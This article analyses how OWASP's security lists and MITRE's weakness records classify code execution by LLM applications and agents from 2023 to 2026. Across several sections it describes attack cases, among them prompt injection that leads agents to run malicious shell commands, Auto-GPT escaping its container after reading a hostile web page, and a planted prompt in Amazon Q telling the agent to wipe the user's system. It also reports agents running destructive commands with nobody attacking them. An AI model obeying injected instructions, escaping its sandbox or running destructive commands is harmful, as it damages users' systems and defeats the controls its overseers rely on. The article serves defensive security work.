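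Some organizations use CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three vulnerabilities under it, including a November 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Three is a small number, but it suggests that people who classify flaws find a category for model output useful, even where MITRE would prefer an older one.

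MITRE can also record a flaw as a chain, in which one weakness leads to another. One example under CWE-1427 is a library that uses a model to turn questions into database queries and then draws the results. An attacker could alter the prompt so that the library ran arbitrary Python in place of the drawing code. MITRE classifies this as CWE-1427, for the prompt the attacker could manipulate, followed by CWE-94, for running the code that came back. The record keeps the two mistakes separate, as OWASP's later versions do, but also preserves the sequence that the old LLM04 tried to describe in a single entry.

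## Code execution in OWASP's lists from 2024 to 2026

The next edition of OWASP's LLM list, published in November 2024 and dated 2025, moved insecure output handling from second place to fifth and renamed it "improper output handling". Code execution still had no entry of its own. John Sotiropoulos, who had explained the 2023 ranking to Infosecurity Magazine, later co-led OWASP's work on agents. His slide set *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly summarizes each entry of the 2025 list and mentions remote code execution only under improper output handling. That summary lists five possible results of unchecked output: two attacks on web users, server-side request forgery (SSRF), privilege escalation (gaining rights that an account should not have) and, last, remote code execution.

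The 2025 edition also had no entry for insecure plugin design, one of the three entries that mentioned remote code execution in version 1.1. That subject seems to have moved to the entry on excessive agency. Sotiropoulos's summary of that entry covers "extensions, tools, or plugins" and describes agents that choose their own tools and use the output of one step to choose the next.

### A second list, for agents

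OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with "2026" in its title. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) wrote the list. The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)", which gave code execution its own heading again almost two and a half years after the old LLM04 disappeared.

The list's leaders thought that excessive agency no longer covered the subject well enough. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to go deeper into the security of agents. In OWASP's (2025) press release, Steve Wilson said that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year and brought "a different class of threats" into view.

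ASI05 had a forerunner in OWASP's guidance on agents, a series that began in February 2025. The first guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17 threats in its December version, which OWASP revised to match the new Top 10. Threat T11, "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks", covers attackers who exploit an environment where an agent runs generated code. OWASP gives three scenarios:

- An attacker gets an agent that manages servers to write setup scripts with hidden commands, which extract passwords and turn off logging.
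- A system that automates office workflows runs generated scripts containing backdoors.
- An attacker uses ambiguous wording to make an email agent send out confidential messages.

The email scenario doesn't clearly involve an attacker's code, since the agent may only be using mail functions it already has. LLM04's scope was loose in the same way. The guide's section on tool misuse describes an attacker using prompt injection to make an agent run a malicious shell command. This closely resembles LLM04's reverse shell scenario and seems to fit more naturally under T11.

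OWASP introduces T11 mainly by contrast with the LLM list. It says that, unlike in prompt injection and improper output handling, agents with tools "can be directly manipulated" into executing unauthorized commands. The contrast is weak, because NVIDIA's testers had manipulated LangChain's calculator just as directly in 2023. A better reason for a separate threat is that an agent with access to several systems can carry out many steps before a person looks at any of them.

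### What ASI05 covers

On a slide still marked as a release candidate, Sotiropoulos defines ASI05 as unsafe code generation, deserialization or shell execution "triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs". Deserialization rebuilds a program's data from a stored or transmitted form, and can run code if the data is malicious.

Velida describes the entry more fully in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, a guide for developers. Velida says the entry concerns unexpected or adversarial execution that leads to compromise of the host or container, lasting access for an attacker, or escape from a sandbox. An online lesson from Snyk lists the same outcomes.

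OWASP had thus returned to sorting risks by result, at least for this entry. Velida and Snyk both explain that these outcomes call for protection around the running code, beyond the usual controls on tools, a reason missing from the 2023 draft. Sandboxing therefore has an obvious place here, which it lacked in the LLM list.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate the entry with Auto-GPT. In the version on Sotiropoulos's slides, the agent visits an attacker's web page during a routine task and follows an instruction to run a script, which breaks out of the Docker container and reaches the host. This is apparently the escape that researchers reported before Liu and colleagues studied the applications of 2023. If so, OWASP's main example for its new entry is about as old as the entry OWASP dropped.

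Velida quotes OWASP's remedies, which include the following:

- Follow the advice for improper output handling, including input validation and output encoding, when an agent generates code.
- Keep agents away from production systems, the live systems that customers use, and test generated software for security before releasing it.
- Ban `eval` in production agents and trace untrusted data through generated code.
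- Run code in sandboxed containers with limits on network access, and never from the administrator account.
- Separate one user session from another, give each agent only the permissions it needs, and put a check between writing code and running it.
- Require a person's approval for runs with elevated privileges, and keep a reviewed list of what may run automatically.

The first remedy makes ASI05 an extension of improper output handling. ASI05 is less closely related to prompt injection, which Velida describes as one of several ways to turn text into running code, along with tool misuse and unsafe serialization.

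Velida applies the entry to an agent that answers questions about the developer's own health data. The agent has 12 read-only tools and no shell or interpreter. A tool that expects a date rejects anything else the model supplies, which resembles NVIDIA's advice to match a model's reply to a fixed set of functions. Velida argues that ASI05 still matters because the agent runs in a container that an attacker might compromise. That is a fair reason to harden the container, but the date checks are ordinary output handling, and the advice on generated code is of little use because the agent never generates any.

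### ASI05 beside the 2023 entry

The two entries are similar in subject and quite different in their remedies.

| Point | LLM04, May 2023 | ASI05, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | An attacker's prompt in ordinary language | Crafted prompts, poisoned inputs, tool misuse, unsafe serialization, or faulty code from the model itself |
| Result | Code, commands or actions on the host | Compromise of the host or container, lasting access, or escape from a sandbox |
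| Checks | On user input | On input and output, and between writing code and running it |
| Isolation | A sandbox around the model's environment | A sandbox around the running code, with limits on files and network access |
| Human approval | None | For runs with elevated privileges |
| Review | Regular audits of the environment and access controls | Security tests before release and version control for the list of automatic actions |
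| Records | Logs of interactions with the model | Logs of changes to important files |
| Main example | A prompt that opens a reverse shell | Auto-GPT's escape from its container |

The most useful change is the check between writing code and running it, because LLM04 omitted this step. ASI05 also states more clearly that the sandbox belongs around the running code.

ASI05 also doesn't require an attacker. A model may write dangerous code by mistake, and Velida points to "vibe coding", in which people run generated software without fully reviewing it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this wider scope. It catalogs 487 publicly disclosed events, and in 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action. Nobody had attacked the system in 38 of those 336 cases, yet 34 of the 38 caused real harm. These cases aren't all code execution,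 but the paper lists destructive shell commands among the failures without an attacker. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

The entries still overlap, which was also a weakness of the 2023 draft. Kumar and colleagues matched their records to the agent list and assigned more than one entry to 350 of the 451 records within the list's scope. They use ASI02, tool misuse, when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions, and ASI05 when execution reaches "a path that should not have been executable". That test works well for a calculator that opens a shell, but it is much harder to apply to a coding agent, which needs a shell to do its job.

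### Whose code, and with what permissions

Coding agents run shell commands as part of their normal work, such as editing files, installing software libraries and running tests. Whether a command is a security problem depends on where it came from and what it can access.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) includes the origin of a command in its rule for auditing an agent's records. An event counts as ASI05 if the agent passed a tool dangerous content that went beyond the expected input, the command came from an untrusted source without the user's explicit authorization, and the command affected the system when it ran. If a developer asks an agent to delete a folder of old test results, the deletion is ordinary work, but the same command would be an attack if it came from a web page the agent had read.

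Users rarely authorize individual commands. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug lets it choose the commands, often after it has read a stranger's bug report. Attackers can also make text seem to come from a more trustworthy source than it does. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports code execution through this method in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

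Coding agents commonly inherit the broad credentials of the person using them, according to *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), so permissions matter more. An attacker's code usually got the application's permissions on a 2023 web server, but on a developer's computer it may get source code, passwords and the right to publish software. The paper therefore names sandboxing as its control for ASI05, on the assumption that malicious text has already reached the model.

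Asking the user to approve a command is a different kind of protection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes its approval requirement for sensitive file locations as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". The gate determines whether the agent may act, while a sandbox limits which files and network connections a running command can reach. Approval also depends on the user's attention. OWASP lists a separate threat in which attackers overwhelm reviewers with requests until they approve them in a hurry.

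A 2025 incident involving Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q, shows how hard it can be to judge a command by its origin. According to OWASP, an attacker inserted a prompt into the public code repository for the agent's Visual Studio Code extension, telling the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0, which affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt did not work as intended. The CVE catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2025-8217.

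The malicious instruction arrived inside an official release, not from the user or a web page, so an agent that treated its own software as trusted would have had no basis for rejecting it. Even if the prompt had worked, a sandbox limited to the developer's project folder would probably have prevented most of the damage.

OWASP classified this incident in two ways in the same month. The agent guide lists it under supply chain attacks, because the attacker tampered with the product before users received it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of tool misuse. The attacker intended to run destructive commands on the developer's computer, which would also have fitted ASI05. A security team counting code execution incidents would have to look under all three headings.

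### The 2026 LLM list and its incident data

OWASP (2026) published the next edition of the LLM list on 3 August 2026. Earlier editions had relied on expert judgment. For this one, Wilson told ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%, according to Cyber Security News.

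The table combines the 2025 order with the new one, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 |
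| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an application stores and finds text for a model) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Improper output handling, the closest successor to the old LLM04, fell the furthest. All five entries that had ranked below it in 2025 moved above it. Running unchecked output may still be as dangerous as before, since a rank shows only an entry's position relative to the others. The entry's scope grew, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that it now explicitly covers output sent to a terminal (the text window in which many coding agents work) and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's reply.

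A ranking or an incident count shows little by itself, as prompt injection illustrates. It stayed first because practitioners voted for it, although incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer clear examples reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to test, since the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried.

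In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Its rise matters for code execution because the entry covers agents that have a shell they don't need, or more permissions than their task requires.

None of these figures measures code execution directly. The LLM list has no category for it, so an incident in which an agent ran an attacker's commands could count as prompt injection, excessive agency, improper output handling or a supply chain problem. Some of the movement between entries may come from how incidents are classified. A web application that runs a model's output unchecked is easily classed as improper output handling, but excessive agency may seem the better label when an agent runs that output in a shell its developer gave it on purpose.

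The records also describe different kinds of events. Vulnerability databases list flaws, including ones that nobody is known to have exploited, such as the one in LangChain's calculator, while harm databases list cases in which something went wrong for somebody. Kumar and colleagues separated the two in their catalog. Of the 336 cases in which a generative system acted, 242 were research demonstrations or flaws reported by researchers or vendors, and only three of those involved real harm. One research website was the first source for 75 of the 336. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such counts reflect who publishes, and they warn against using their ASI codes to estimate how common each risk is.

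The advice in OWASP's 2026 edition depends less on these counts than the ranking does. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. The 2023 draft put input checks first. OWASP also expanded the links between the LLM list and the agent list, where code execution still has its own heading.
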